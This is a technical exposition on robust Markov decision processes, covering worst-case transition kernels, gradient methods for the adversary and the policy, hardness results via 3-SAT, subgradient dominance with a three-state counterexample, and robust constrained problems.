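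This matters for the gradient, which needs to know how often the policy visits each state under P⋆. Let n₀(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s under the nominal model, which is d(s)/(1−γ). Let n_z(s) be the same count for a nominal run that starts from z instead of μ. Since z has negative entries, n_z is a difference between two counts. Write b(s) for the average radius Σₐ π(a|s)βₛₐ, and let B = Σ n₀(s)b(s) and B_z = Σ n_z(s)b(s). The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, then yields

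n⋆(s) = n₀(s) + γB/(1 − γB_z) · n_z(s).

The robust gradient for a tabular policy is n⋆(s) times the robust Q-value. As under contamination, the gradient has one term for the nominal run and one for the runs that the adversary's shifts start.

We can check the formula on the all-safe policy from the earlier two-state example. We replace the contamination with a total variation ball of radius 0.1, so z is −1 on the good state g and +1 on the bad state b. At γ = 0.9, a nominal run from g makes 10 discounted visits to g and none to b, while one from b makes 9 to g and 1 to b. So n_z is −1 on g and +1 on b, B is 1 and B_z is 0. The formula gives 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 visits to g. Contamination gives the same number, as expected, because both adversaries send this policy to b a tenth of the time.

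With an s-rectangular ball, the actions in a state share one budget, and the adversary puts more of it on actions the policy takes often. For an L2 ball, the adversary's gain in state s is βₛ κ(V) times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even split between two actions. Randomising therefore reduces this gain, which helps to explain why optimal policies for s-rectangular sets may have to randomise.

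Because the robust gradient can be computed from nominal quantities and one direction, it takes little more time to compute than the ordinary one. Both take time of order S²A log(1/ε), with S states and A actions, while generic convex optimisation takes S⁴A log(1/ε) for sa-rectangular sets and S⁴A³ log(1/ε) for s-rectangular ones. Kumar, Derman and colleagues timed the methods on random models with between 10 and 500 states. For L1 balls, their robust gradient took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the ordinary one, while a version that solved linear programs took 326 times as long on the smallest sa-rectangular model and 925 times as long on the largest. Linear programming is a weak baseline here, however, because sorting the next states by value and moving probability greedily, as above, solves the same sa-rectangular problem exactly.

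The formulas are fast partly because they do not enforce nonnegative probabilities, so the balls may contain impossible models. In the example above, the L2 formula subtracts 0.008 from the middle state's probability, which would make a nominal probability of 0.005 negative. The computed cost is then still an upper bound on the true worst case, but a more pessimistic one than necessary. The rank-one formula does not apply to KL sets, because there the shift in each row also depends on that row's nominal probabilities.

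### Gradient ascent on the kernel

The adversary can also search by gradient. For a fixed policy, the derivative of the cost with respect to one transition probability is

∂J/∂P(s′|s,a) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γV(s′)],

where d and V belong to the current kernel P. Wang, Ho and Petrik take a step in this direction and project the result back onto the uncertainty set. The cost is not concave in P, so ascent could in principle stop at a poor local maximum. They prove that it does not if the set is convex and rectangular and the starting distribution covers every state.

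The proof is the adversary's version of gradient dominance. Let P⋆ be a worst kernel. The adversary's shortfall at P is

J(π, P⋆) − J(π, P) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d⋆(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ (P⋆ − P)(s′|s,a) [c(s,a) + γV(s′)].

The weights d⋆ are the visits under P⋆, whereas the gradient at P weights the same local gains by the visits under P. In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the best available distribution in each state separately, so no local gain is negative, and changing the weights can shrink the total only by a bounded factor. Without rectangularity, a gain in one state may come with a loss in another, and the two can cancel when weighted by the visits under P even if their sum would be positive under d⋆.

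The number of steps in the theorem is 32γS³AD²/((1−γ)⁶ε²), where D is the largest possible ratio of d(s) to μ(s). For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, uniform starts, accuracy ε = 0.1 and D at its upper limit of 10, this is about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps. The number of steps is polynomial, but it is too many to run in practice.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a much better bound with a method they call Transition Mirror Ascent. For an sa-rectangular set, it updates each row by

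P_{t+1}(·|s,a) = the p in 𝒫ₛₐ that maximises ηγ Σₛ′ p(s′)V_t(s′) − B(p, P_t(·|s,a)).

V_t is the value function under the current kernel, η is a step size, and B is a Bregman divergence, a distance-like function such as half the squared Euclidean distance or the KL divergence. In projected ascent, the factor d(s)π(a|s) scales the gradient for each row, so rows that the policy rarely uses hardly change. Transition Mirror Ascent weights the divergence by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

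The method again reaches the true worst kernel if the set of kernels is convex and rectangular and the starting distribution covers every state. With a large enough constant step size, it needs at most (M+1)/((1−γ)²ε) iterations to reach error ε, where M bounds the same mismatch as D. This limit is 11,000 iterations in the example with 10 states. If the step size grows geometrically, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1−γ)/M per iteration, so the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε).

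Wang, Xu and colleagues place no upper limit on the step size η. As η goes to infinity, the divergence no longer affects the update, which picks the distribution that attains the support function of V_t. Since V_t is the exact value of the current kernel, this is policy iteration by the adversary. By the standard analysis of policy iteration, the largest error in any state shrinks at least as fast as under robust Bellman iteration, which needs 22 steps at γ = 0.9 to cut it tenfold. The theorem's factor in the same example is 0.99, so the same reduction would take 229 steps. There is therefore little reason to take small steps when the table is small and the support functions are easy to compute. Gradient ascent is more useful when the kernel is too large to store as a table.

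### Kernels with few parameters

A kernel for 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million entries. Wang, Ho and Petrik replace them by a formula modelled on the KL worst case:

P(s′|s,a) ∝ P₀(s′|s,a) exp( θᵀφ(s′)/λₛₐ ).

Here φ(s′) is a short list of features of the next state, and the adversary controls the weights θ and the positive numbers λₛₐ. If θᵀφ matched the robust value function exactly and each λₛₐ solved its own dual problem, the formula would give the KL worst kernel. It still has one λ per state-action pair, 10,000 in this case. Wang, Xu and colleagues also compute λ from features of the state-action pair, so the number of parameters no longer depends on the number of states. For continuous states, they propose a mixture of normal distributions whose means and weights the adversary can vary within limits.

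The gradient has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient. Writing ξ for all the adversary's parameters,

∂J/∂ξ = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∂log P(s′|s,a)/∂ξ · (c(s,a) + γV(s′)) ],

where the expectation is over the states, actions and next states that arise under the current kernel. The adversary can therefore estimate it from simulated trajectories. For θ, the derivative of the logarithm is the feature vector of the observed next state minus its expected value, divided by λₛₐ. Each step makes transitions more likely if they led somewhere more expensive than expected.

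Neither paper proves that ascent on these parameters finds the worst kernel. One θ affects every row, so the set is generally not rectangular and the dominance argument no longer applies. The uncertainty set is also now a ball around a reference value of ξ, and a small change in ξ may change the transition probabilities a lot. Wang, Ho and Petrik tested the approach on an inventory problem, where a retailer decides how much stock to order without knowing the exact transition probabilities. Their policy had a much lower worst-case cost than one from a non-robust policy gradient. This suggests that the parametric adversary was useful in training, but not that it found the worst kernel in the set.

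### When the set is not rectangular

Gradient ascent can fail to find the worst model even in a small example. Suppose one unknown parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets the transition probabilities from three states. From the start, the system goes left with probability p and right otherwise. From the left it reaches a bad state with probability p, and from the right with probability 0.9(1−p). The total probability of reaching the bad state is p² + 0.9(1−p)², which has a local maximum of 0.9 at p = 0 and a global maximum of 1 at p = 1. Gradient ascent from any p below 0.47 goes to p = 0 instead of p = 1.

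Trying many values of p solves the problem when p is the only unknown, but there is no general remedy when there are many unknowns. Evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general sets, by the earlier Hamiltonian cycle argument. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that it is strongly NP-hard for non-rectangular polyhedra, meaning that it is hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small. Unless P = NP, no method can guarantee an answer for these polyhedra in time polynomial in the problem size and the number of correct digits.

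Non-rectangular sets are still useful for statistical reasons. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, by Li, Kuhn and Sutter, notes that with plenty of data the smallest confidence sets around an estimated kernel are ellipsoids, which are not rectangular. The paper offers two ways to search such sets for the worst kernel. Both require the set to be convex, and describe the kernel either by q free parameters ξ or by its own entries.

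The first is projected Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with deliberate noise:

ξ ← Proj( ξ + η∇J + √(2ηT) · w ),

where w is a fresh vector of standard normal noise and T is a temperature. The noise lets the search leave local maxima. In the example above, it can carry p from the wrong end over the dip at 0.47. After many steps the distribution of ξ is close to one proportional to exp(J/T), which concentrates on the global maxima as T falls.

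Li, Kuhn and Sutter prove that this method finds a kernel whose expected cost is within ε of the worst case, for any convex, compact parameter set with a non-empty interior. However, the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with a power of q above 1, and as 1/ε to a power above 4. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so a user cannot calculate from it when to stop. A guarantee for a single run requires even more steps. To be within 0.1 of the worst case with 95% probability, their bound requires an expected error of 0.005, and by the theorem's formula this 20-fold reduction multiplies the number of steps by more than 160,000. The method looks most promising when a few physical unknowns, such as friction or payload, determine the whole kernel, because q is then small even if there are many states. Li, Kuhn and Sutter also report that on rectangular sets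 its running time was competitive with deterministic gradient methods.

Their second method, conservative policy iteration, gives up the global guarantee for speed. At the current kernel P it replaces the cost by its linear approximation and finds the kernel in the set that maximises this approximation. That is a convex problem even if the set is not rectangular. The method then moves P part of the way towards the solution and repeats until the predicted gain falls below ε, which takes a number of iterations of order 1/ε². The final kernel satisfies

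worst-case cost − cost found ≤ δ_d (2ε + δ_𝒫).

δ_𝒫 measures how far the set 𝒫 is from being rectangular. It is the largest difference, over all starting kernels, between the best linearised gain in the smallest s-rectangular set containing 𝒫 and the best in 𝒫 itself. The factor δ_d is the largest ratio between the visits to a state under any two kernels in that larger set. If 𝒫 is s-rectangular, δ_𝒫 is zero and the method finds the worst kernel to any accuracy. By the paper's calculation, it then needs fewer iterations than Wang, Ho and Petrik's projected ascent by a factor of S³A, which is 2,000 with 10 states and 2 actions. For other sets, an error of δ_d δ_𝒫 may remain however long the method runs. In the example with left and right, this method also goes to p = 0 if it starts below 0.47.

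The bound also requires that, under the fixed policy and every kernel in the larger rectangular set, the system can get from any state to any other. A problem with a state that the system never leaves, such as a crash or a patient's death, violates this condition.

The policy's cost under any kernel in the set is a lower bound on its worst-case cost, so a search that stops before finding the worst kernel makes the policy look safer than it is. Robust Bellman iteration on the surrounding rectangular set gives an upper bound. In the example, the two bounds are 0.9 and 1. An engineer may not need the exact worst-case cost if the bounds are close, but only the upper bound is a guarantee if they are far apart.

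### One budget for the whole kernel

The hardness result is for general polyhedra, and some non-rectangular sets may be easier. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues study a single Lp ball around the entire nominal kernel, where a large error in one row leaves less room for errors in the others. They argue that most of the volume of a rectangular set lies in corners where every row is badly wrong at once. For instance, a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it.

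Their starting point is that the ball is a union of sa-rectangular balls, one for every way of dividing the budget β among the state-action pairs. For each division the worst kernel has the rank-one form described above. The adversary therefore has to choose only the radii bₛₐ and one direction k, which is SA + S numbers in place of S²A. In terms of costs, the most it can add to the nominal cost is

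γ · max over b and k of  ⟨n₀, b⟩ ⟨k, V₀⟩ / (1 − γ⟨k, V_b⟩).

Every quantity here comes from the nominal model. V₀ is the nominal value function, n₀ is the nominal visit count, b(s) is the average of the radii over the policy's actions, and V_b is the value function with the costs replaced by b.

For a small L2 ball, the denominator is close to 1, so k and the radii can be chosen separately. The best k points towards the high-cost states, as before, and the best radii are proportional to how often the policy uses each state-action pair. If a policy spreads 10 discounted visits evenly over 100 pairs, the shared budget adds about a tenth of what the smallest surrounding sa-rectangular set would add, because that set gives every pair the full radius β.

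It is still unknown whether the maximum is easy to compute. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues show that the known hardness proof, which needs a polyhedron with many faces, does not extend to their sets, and they call the problem "potentially tractable". But this does not give a polynomial-time algorithm, and the fraction is not concave in b and k together. They report that their algorithm clearly outperforms brute-force search and present it as the first evaluation method for non-rectangular uncertainty in the kernel, although Li, Kuhn and Sutter had published one in 2023.

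## When a stationary policy is globally optimal

Even with exact subgradients, descent only brings the policy close to a stationary point. In an ordinary MDP whose starting distribution covers every state, that is enough, because every stationary policy is optimal. But some robust MDPs have stationary policies whose cost is several times that of the best policy. In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues showed that stationary policies are not always optimal in robust MDPs with compact uncertainty sets, and that two published proofs to the contrary contain errors.

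### Subgradient dominance

The robust version of gradient dominance has to allow for kinks. The worst-case cost Φ is subgradient-dominant with constant D if, for every policy π,

Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ D · G(π),  with G(π) = min over g in ∂Φ(π) of max over π′ of Σₛₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) g(s,a).

The inner maximum is the same first-order decrease as in an ordinary MDP, with g as the slope. The outer minimum is taken over subgradients and finds the one that makes this decrease smallest. A policy is therefore stationary, with G(π) = 0, if some weighted average of the tied gradients gives no decrease in any direction.

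G is awkward to use directly because it can stay large however close a policy is to the optimum. In the V-shaped example, the policy x = 0.501 has a cost only 0.005 above the minimum. It has a single worst model, with slope 4.74, so moving from x = 0.501 to x = 0 would lower the cost by 2.37 to first order. G is therefore 2.37 at x = 0.501, although it is zero at x = 1/2. Descent may keep moving around x = 1/2 forever without reaching a policy where G is small.

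### From nearly stationary to nearly optimal

The usual remedy is to measure progress on a smoothed version of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

M(π) = min over policies π′ of [ Φ(π′) + ρ‖π − π′‖² ],  with ρ = 2|A|/(1−γ)³.

The policy that attains the minimum is called the proximal point, π̂. It is unique because Φ is weakly convex. Adding (ρ/2)‖π‖² makes Φ convex, as in the proof of Danskin's theorem, and the penalty in M is twice as strong. The envelope is differentiable everywhere, with gradient ∇M(π) = 2ρ(π − π̂). In the V-shaped example, with ρ = 4,000, the envelope replaces the tip with a parabola that extends about 0.0003 to either side and whose slope shrinks to zero at x = 1/2.

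A step of size η against any subgradient satisfies

M(next policy) ≤ M(π) − (η/2)‖∇M(π)‖² + ρη²L²,

where L = √|A|/(1−γ)² bounds the length of the subgradients. A step can raise Φ, but it lowers M unless ∇M is already small for that step size. Since M can only fall by a limited amount in total, T steps of size 1/√T must include one where ‖∇M‖² is of order 1/√T, and so ‖∇M‖ is of order T^(−1/4). This holds for any compact uncertainty set.

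Because of dominance, a policy π with a small ∇M(π) also has a small excess cost. The proximal point π̂ is nearly stationary, with G(π̂) at most 2√|S| · ‖∇M(π)‖, so its excess cost is at most 2D√|S| · ‖∇M(π)‖. The policy π lies within ‖∇M(π)‖/(2ρ) of π̂, and this distance adds little to the excess cost. The excess cost of the best policy found in T steps is therefore at most a constant multiple of T^(−1/4). Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

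Kitamura and colleagues bound the number of steps by |A|⁴|S|²/(ε⁴(1−γ)¹⁸(min μ)⁴), up to a constant. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, a uniform starting distribution and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 4 × 10³¹ steps. Policy gradient needs only on the order of 1/ε steps on ordinary MDPs, and it is not known whether the robust rate can be improved.

### Two proofs with errors

Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that the excess cost of π is at most a constant times ‖∇M(π)‖ for every compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not. Their proof takes a subgradient ξ at the proximal point and bounds the excess cost there by a positive constant times the sum of the entries of −ξ. The entries of ξ are averages of visits multiplied by Q-values, so they are nonnegative when costs are nonnegative. The bound is then at most zero, and since the excess cost is never negative, the inequality can hold only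 if the proximal point is already optimal.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues noticed this error and offered a new proof in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024). The first half of the proof is sound. If P is a worst kernel for π, the excess worst-case cost of π is no larger than its excess cost in the ordinary MDP with kernel P, which ordinary gradient dominance bounds. Since this holds for every worst kernel, the excess worst-case cost is at most D times the smallest first-order decrease among the gradients of the individual worst kernels.

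The second half replaces that smallest value with the smallest one among all weighted averages of the gradients, citing a minimax theorem. However, an average can offer less improvement than any of the gradients in it. Suppose the tied gradients are −1 and 1, and the policy can move by any amount between −1 and 1. The best move gains 1 against either gradient alone, but no move gains anything against their equal-weight average, which is 0. The paper now has an erratum withdrawing the result.

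If a stationary policy has only one worst-case kernel, there is nothing to average, so the policy must be optimal. A stationary policy can therefore be suboptimal only when two or more kernels tie for worst.

### A trap with three states

Kitamura and colleagues found such a tie in a problem with three states, two actions and two kernels. Every transition is deterministic, and the only cost is 1 for leaving state s₊. The process starts in s₁ with probability 0.45, in s₂ with probability 0.45 and in s₊ with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

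| From | P₁, action a₁ | P₁, action a₂ | P₂, action a₁ | P₂, action a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₁ | s₊ | s₂ | s₁ |
| s₂ | s₁ | s₂ | s₂ | s₊ |
| s₊ | s₂ | s₂ | s₁ | s₁ |

The kernel P₂ is P₁ with s₁ and s₂ swapped. A policy that always picks a₁ never enters s₊, so it incurs a cost only on runs that start there, and its expected cost is 0.1 under both kernels. A policy that always picks a₂ has an expected cost of 0.505 under both. Under P₁, for example, runs from s₁ pass through s₊ once and then stay in s₂ permanently, so the expected cost is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.505.

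The always-a₂ policy has five times the cost of the best policy, yet every small change makes it worse. Under P₁, choosing a₁ in s₁ only delays the visit to s₊ by one step. This lowers the cost by 0.09 per discounted visit to s₁, and there are only 0.45 such visits. Choosing a₁ in s₂, where the process would otherwise stay safely, sends it back to s₁, and a₂ then leads to s₊. This raises the cost by 0.81 per discounted visit to s₂, and there are 9.045 such visits. Under P₂, the effects in s₁ and s₂ are swapped. The table gives the first-order effect of moving one percentage point of probability from a₂ to a₁.

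| Where the policy shifts towards a₁ | Change in cost under P₁ | Change in cost under P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ only | −0.0004 | +0.073 |
| s₂ only | +0.073 | −0.0004 |
| Both states | +0.073 | +0.073 |

Each shift raises the cost under at least one kernel, and the worst-case cost rises too. If the policy picks a₁ with the same probability p in both states, the worst-case cost rises from 0.505 at p = 0 to about 1.94 at p = 0.5. It falls below 0.505 only when p exceeds about 0.95.

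Starting from the always-a₂ policy, projected subgradient descent may first follow the gradient for P₁, which slightly raises the probability of a₁ in s₁. P₂ is then the only worst kernel. Following its much steeper gradient returns the probability of a₁ in s₁ to zero and slightly raises it in s₂, which makes P₁ the worst kernel again. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step size η, the action probabilities never move more than 3η from their starting values.

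An ordinary MDP with kernel P₁ has no such suboptimal stationary policy, because the policy could use a₁ in s₁, where it helps, and keep a₂ in s₂. With P₂ also in the set, a change that helps in one state under P₁ does harm in that state under P₂. The always-a₁ policy is better because it changes how often the process visits each state. Under P₁ it makes 9.36 discounted visits to s₁ and 0.54 to s₂, so it improves on the current policy by 9.36 × 0.09 − 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.405. The gradient weights the same saving and loss per visit by the current policy's visits, and with those weights the loss is far larger.

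### Why no other algorithm can fix this in general

A cleverer search might escape from this particular trap, but no efficient method can escape from all of them unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for any fixed γ between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of optimal is NP-hard for finite sets of kernels whenever

ε < γ³/(2(1−γ)).

At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 3.65 and no cost exceeds 10, so even a crude approximation is hard to find.

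The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The robust MDP has one kernel per clause. The kernel the adversary chooses takes the process to the state for its clause, where the policy picks one of the clause's three variables. In that variable's state, the policy chooses true or false. If the choice satisfies the clause, the process incurs no cost. Otherwise, it incurs a cost of 1 at every later step.

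Because the policy is memoryless, its choice in a variable's state cannot depend on the clause. If an assignment satisfies the formula, a policy that follows it has cost 0 under every kernel. If no assignment does, then setting each variable to the truth value the policy is more likely to choose leaves some clause unsatisfied. Under that clause's kernel, the policy makes the wrong choice with probability at least 1/2, whichever variable it picks. Since costs begin at the third step, the policy's cost is at least γ³/(2(1−γ)). We could therefore tell whether the formula is satisfiable from any policy whose cost exceeds the optimum by less than this amount.

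The earlier hardness results, such as the one based on Hamiltonian cycles, concern the adversary's problem and don't rule out that policy search is easy once that problem is solved. Here the adversary only has to compare a finite list of kernels. This takes polynomial time, as does computing an exact subgradient, so the difficulty lies in choosing the policy. Φ therefore cannot be subgradient-dominant with a polynomially bounded D on these problems, because descent would then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The construction starts every run in one state, but Kitamura and colleagues note that giving the other states a small starting probability preserves the hardness for a smaller ε.

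The number of kernels in the proof grows with the number of clauses. The three-state example shows that descent can fail with two kernels, but not that two-kernel problems are hard for every method.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues prove that Φ is subgradient-dominant under two assumptions, with the same constant as in an ordinary MDP, D = 1/((1−γ) min μ). The first is that μ covers every state. The second is that, for each policy, either all the worst models share one transition kernel or one of them has a Q-value at least as high as the others' for every state and action. In the latter case, that model's Q-function is the robust action-value function.

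Suppose models 1 to k tie as worst for π. They may differ in their costs, their kernels or both. For model i, let nᵢ(s) be the discounted number of visits to s under π, let nᵢ⋆(s) be the number under the optimal robust policy π⋆, and let Aᵢ(s,a) = Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s,a) be the saving from taking a once instead of following π. The excess cost of π is at most

Σₛ nᵢ⋆(s) Σₐ π⋆(a|s) Aᵢ(s,a)  for every i,

because model i is worst for π but may not be worst for π⋆. If the subgradient is the average of the k gradients with weights αᵢ, the largest first-order decrease is

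Σₛ maxₐ Σᵢ αᵢ nᵢ(s) Aᵢ(s,a).

Dominance requires the excess cost to be at most D times this for all weights. The comparison of visits used for the ordinary MDP also holds between different kernels, so nᵢ⋆(s) ≤ D nⱼ(s) for any two models i and j.

If all models share one kernel, the visits are the same in every model and only the savings differ. The average of the bounds on the excess cost, with weights αᵢ, is then at most Σₛ n⋆(s) maxₐ Σᵢ αᵢAᵢ(s,a). The savings average to zero under π, so the maximum is never negative, and replacing n⋆ by D·n can only increase the sum. The new sum is D times the first-order decrease. With several kernels, the visits can differ between models, so they cannot be taken outside the average, and in the three-state example that changes the sign.

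Now suppose that model 1 has the highest Q-values. Its value function is at least as high as that of any other tied model in every state. The tied models' value functions have the same average over μ, which covers every state, so they must be equal. An action therefore saves at least as much in every tied model as it does in model 1. We can apply the bound on the excess cost to model 1, replacing n₁⋆(s) with D times the average of the nᵢ(s) and A₁ with the larger Aᵢ, which again gives D times the first-order decrease. The condition ensures that an improvement under the most pessimistic Q-values is an improvement under every tied model, so the gradients cannot cancel.

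Sa-rectangular sets satisfy the robust-Q condition because the adversary can maximise the expected next value for each state and action separately. R-rectangular sets also satisfy it. For these sets, Q(s,a) is the immediate cost plus γ times a weighted sum of the factors' values, with nonnegative weights, so choosing each factor to have the highest value raises all the Q-values at once.

Suppose the uncertainty set in the three-state example is rectangular, so the adversary can choose the row for each state and action independently from P₁ or P₂. Both s₁ and s₂ can now lead to s₊ under a₂, and the always-a₂ policy has a worst-case value of 4.74 in each. Taking a₁ once lowers this to 4.26 in both states, so descent moves towards a₁. The always-a₁ policy still has a worst-case cost of 0.1. The larger set therefore removes the suboptimal stationary point without raising the best worst-case cost,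 although rectangular sets often do raise it.

Problems with a known kernel and uncertain costs satisfy the unique-kernel condition. Suppose the costs of two actions in one state are either (0, 1) or (1, 0). An even mix of the actions has the same expected cost under both models, but the better action differs between them, so no robust Q exists. Dominance still holds. Problems with a known kernel and uncertain costs include every problem that minimises a convex function of the visitation distribution, such as the distance between the policy's visits and an expert's in imitation learning, because a convex function is the maximum of its tangents and each tangent assigns a fixed cost to every state and action.

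### Penalising the adversary

A designer can also make the worst kernel unique by charging the adversary for departing from the nominal model. In one version, the adversary may choose any next-state distribution p but pays τ times its KL divergence from P₀(·|s,a). For each state and action it then maximises

π(a|s) γ Σₛ′ p(s′)V(s′) − τ KL(p‖P₀),

and the solution is proportional to P₀(s′|s,a) exp(π(a|s)γV(s′)/τ). If two distributions tied for the maximum, their midpoint would have the same average expected value and a strictly lower penalty, so it would do better than both. Only one distribution can be worst.

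This is the tilted distribution from the KL ball, but the designer fixes the temperature λ = τ/(γπ(a|s)) in advance instead of searching for it. In the earlier example with next-state values (0, 1, 3), λ = 3.42 gives the same worst distribution as the ball of radius 0.05. The temperature is high for actions the policy rarely takes, so the adversary hardly changes their transitions.

Most earlier work on penalised adversaries, including a 2024 paper by Zhang, Hu and Li, concerns rectangular sets. Kitamura and colleagues point out that a penalty can work without rectangularity. If the set is convex and (τ/2)‖P − P₀‖² is subtracted from the adversary's objective, a large enough τ outweighs any upward curvature of the cost in P and leaves one maximum. By Wang, Ho and Petrik's bound on that curvature, a τ above 2γ|S|²/(1−γ)³ is enough, which is 180,000 for 10 states at γ = 0.9. But in that example,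 with two actions, a penalty this large would keep the adversary within a Euclidean distance of about 0.005 from the nominal kernel, leaving little robustness. A much smaller τ may suffice in a particular problem, but the general bound does not guarantee this.

Penalising the adversary also changes what the policy optimises. The cost under any kernel in the set is at most the penalised worst-case cost plus the penalty for that kernel, a bound that is tight near the nominal model and loosens further away. The penalised worst-case cost alone is not an upper bound for every kernel in the set.

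### The s-rectangular case

Neither condition covers all s-rectangular sets. The V-shaped example is s-rectangular, and the better action differs between the kernels that tie at x = 1/2, yet Φ is subgradient-dominant with D = 1. Kitamura and colleagues prove the same for a similar problem with two states. They conjecture that dominance holds for s-rectangular sets in general but do not prove it.

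A short argument that is not in the paper supports the conjecture. Take kernels P₁ to P_k that tie as worst for π, and average their gradients with weights αᵢ. Since μ covers every state, all these kernels have the same value function V. In each state s, mix their rows with weights proportional to αᵢnᵢ(s) to get a kernel P̄. The weights differ between states, but s-rectangularity allows the adversary to choose separately in each state. P̄ may lie outside the set if the set is not convex, but adding such mixtures to the set leaves every policy's worst-case cost unchanged because the adversary maximises a linear function in each state.

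V also solves the Bellman equation for P̄, so P̄ is another worst kernel. Its Q-values are the mixed Q-values, and the averaged gradient at (s,a) is the Q-value of P̄ times the positive weighted visit count Σᵢ αᵢnᵢ(s). The proof for one kernel therefore applies with the same D. Without rectangularity, P̄ might combine rows that the adversary cannot use together, as it would in the three-state example. The argument is simple enough to check by hand, but it has not had the scrutiny of a published proof.

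### Robust problems with constraints

Russel and colleagues tackled robust constrained MDPs, where the goal is to minimise the worst-case value of a cost c₀ while keeping the worst-case values of further costs c₁, …, c_N within limits b₁, …, b_N. The usual approach multiplies each constraint violation by a weight λ, adds it to the objective, and runs policy gradient on the sum. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues show that this can fail with one constraint and two kernels, because the gradients of the objective and the constraint, each taken at its own worst kernel, can cancel. In their construction, the weighted sum at a local minimum exceeds its lowest value by at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)), which is 1.69 at γ = 0.9. The erratum does not affect this result.

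The paper proposed to avoid the cancellation by never adding the gradients. Its method guesses a target b₀ for the objective, then minimises the largest violation, max over n of (worst-case cost of cₙ − bₙ), with n running from 0 to N. Each step follows the gradient of the largest current violation. A bisection raises b₀ if some violation remains and lowers it otherwise. The paper claimed that this finds an ε-optimal policy with about ε⁻⁴ robust policy evaluations. But when two violations tie, the subgradients again include averages that can cancel, and the guarantee relied on the faulty minimax step.

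The bisection remains valid. If a subroutine can minimise the largest violation to within a given error, the bisection can use it to find a near-optimal policy, and ten rounds at γ = 0.9 leave a search error of 0.01. The general case still lacks an efficient subroutine. When the kernel is known, the largest violation is a worst case over costs alone, so the unique-kernel condition applies and the method keeps its guarantee for ordinary constrained MDPs. In experiments on random problems with five constraints, the method found feasible policies with low cost for a set of five kernels, for KL sets and for a single kernel, while the weighted-sum methods failed to find feasible policies in some settings. The method's cost could be compared with the true optimum only in the single-kernel case, where the optimum was computed by linear programming.

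The general problem remains hard even with rectangular transitions. Kitamura and colleagues rebuild their 3-SAT construction with an sa-rectangular transition set and one cost function per clause. Each function assigns a cost to the state for its own clause, so the adversary prefers to send the process there. The cost functions now link the adversary's choices, as the kernels did before. Minimising the largest of these worst-case costs to within ε is NP-hard for every ε below γ²/(2(2−γ)), or 0.37 at γ = 0.9. Even deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard.

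This casts doubt on other guarantees for constrained methods. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) consider convex rectangular sets and assume that the constraints can be met with some slack. Their method combines the costs using weights λ, finds the worst kernel for the combined cost and then updates a softmax policy. They claim that with exact gradients the error falls as 1/T, or exponentially fast if the objective also rewards randomness. The adversary's half of the analysis is still valid, because for fixed weights the combined cost is a single cost and Transition Mirror Ascent finds its worst kernel.

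The policy half of the proof has a gap that does not depend on the hardness result. The known 1/T rate applies to descent under one fixed kernel, but the worst kernel changes from step to step. Bossens and Nitanda address this with a lemma stating that any policy parameters can be reached by T descent steps under a fixed kernel from a suitable starting point. But the lemma holds for every policy and every T, so if the constant in the 1/T rate were the same for all starting points, letting T grow would prove that every policy is optimal. The constant must therefore depend on the starting point, which changes with T, so the proof does not establish the rate.

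Even a repaired proof could not guarantee a number of steps polynomial in the problem size unless P = NP, because the 3-SAT construction can meet the method's assumptions. Making its transition sets convex leaves the worst-case costs unchanged, and raising the limits by half the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas provides the slack the method requires. For fixed weights and an sa-rectangular set, minimising the worst case of the combined cost is an ordinary robust MDP, so the dominance theorem applies to tabular policies, but the solution may still violate the constraints. The hardness proof uses one constraint per clause, so problems with only one or two constraints may be easier.

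## Algorithms that solve for the worst model before each policy step

The dominance results guarantee convergence for descent that uses the exact worst model at every step. In practice, an inner loop searches for that model and stops at an approximation. Nested methods hold the policy fixed until the inner loop finds a kernel close enough to the worst one, then update the policy. The required accuracy and the allowable policy step size depend on the uncertainty set.

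### Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient

Wang, Ho and Petrik call their nested method Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient. It starts from any policy table π₀ and a tolerance ε₀, and repeats three operations T times:

1. Find a kernel Pₜ in the uncertainty set under which the cost of the current policy πₜ is within εₜ of its worst-case cost Φ(πₜ).
2. Take a projected gradient step of size η, using the ordinary policy gradient gₜ under Pₜ.
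3. Set the next tolerance to at most γεₜ.

The projection adds the same number to every entry in a row and replaces any negative result with zero, with the number chosen so that the final row sums to one. For instance, if a step turns the row (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.2, −0.4), the projection returns (0.55, 0.45, 0).

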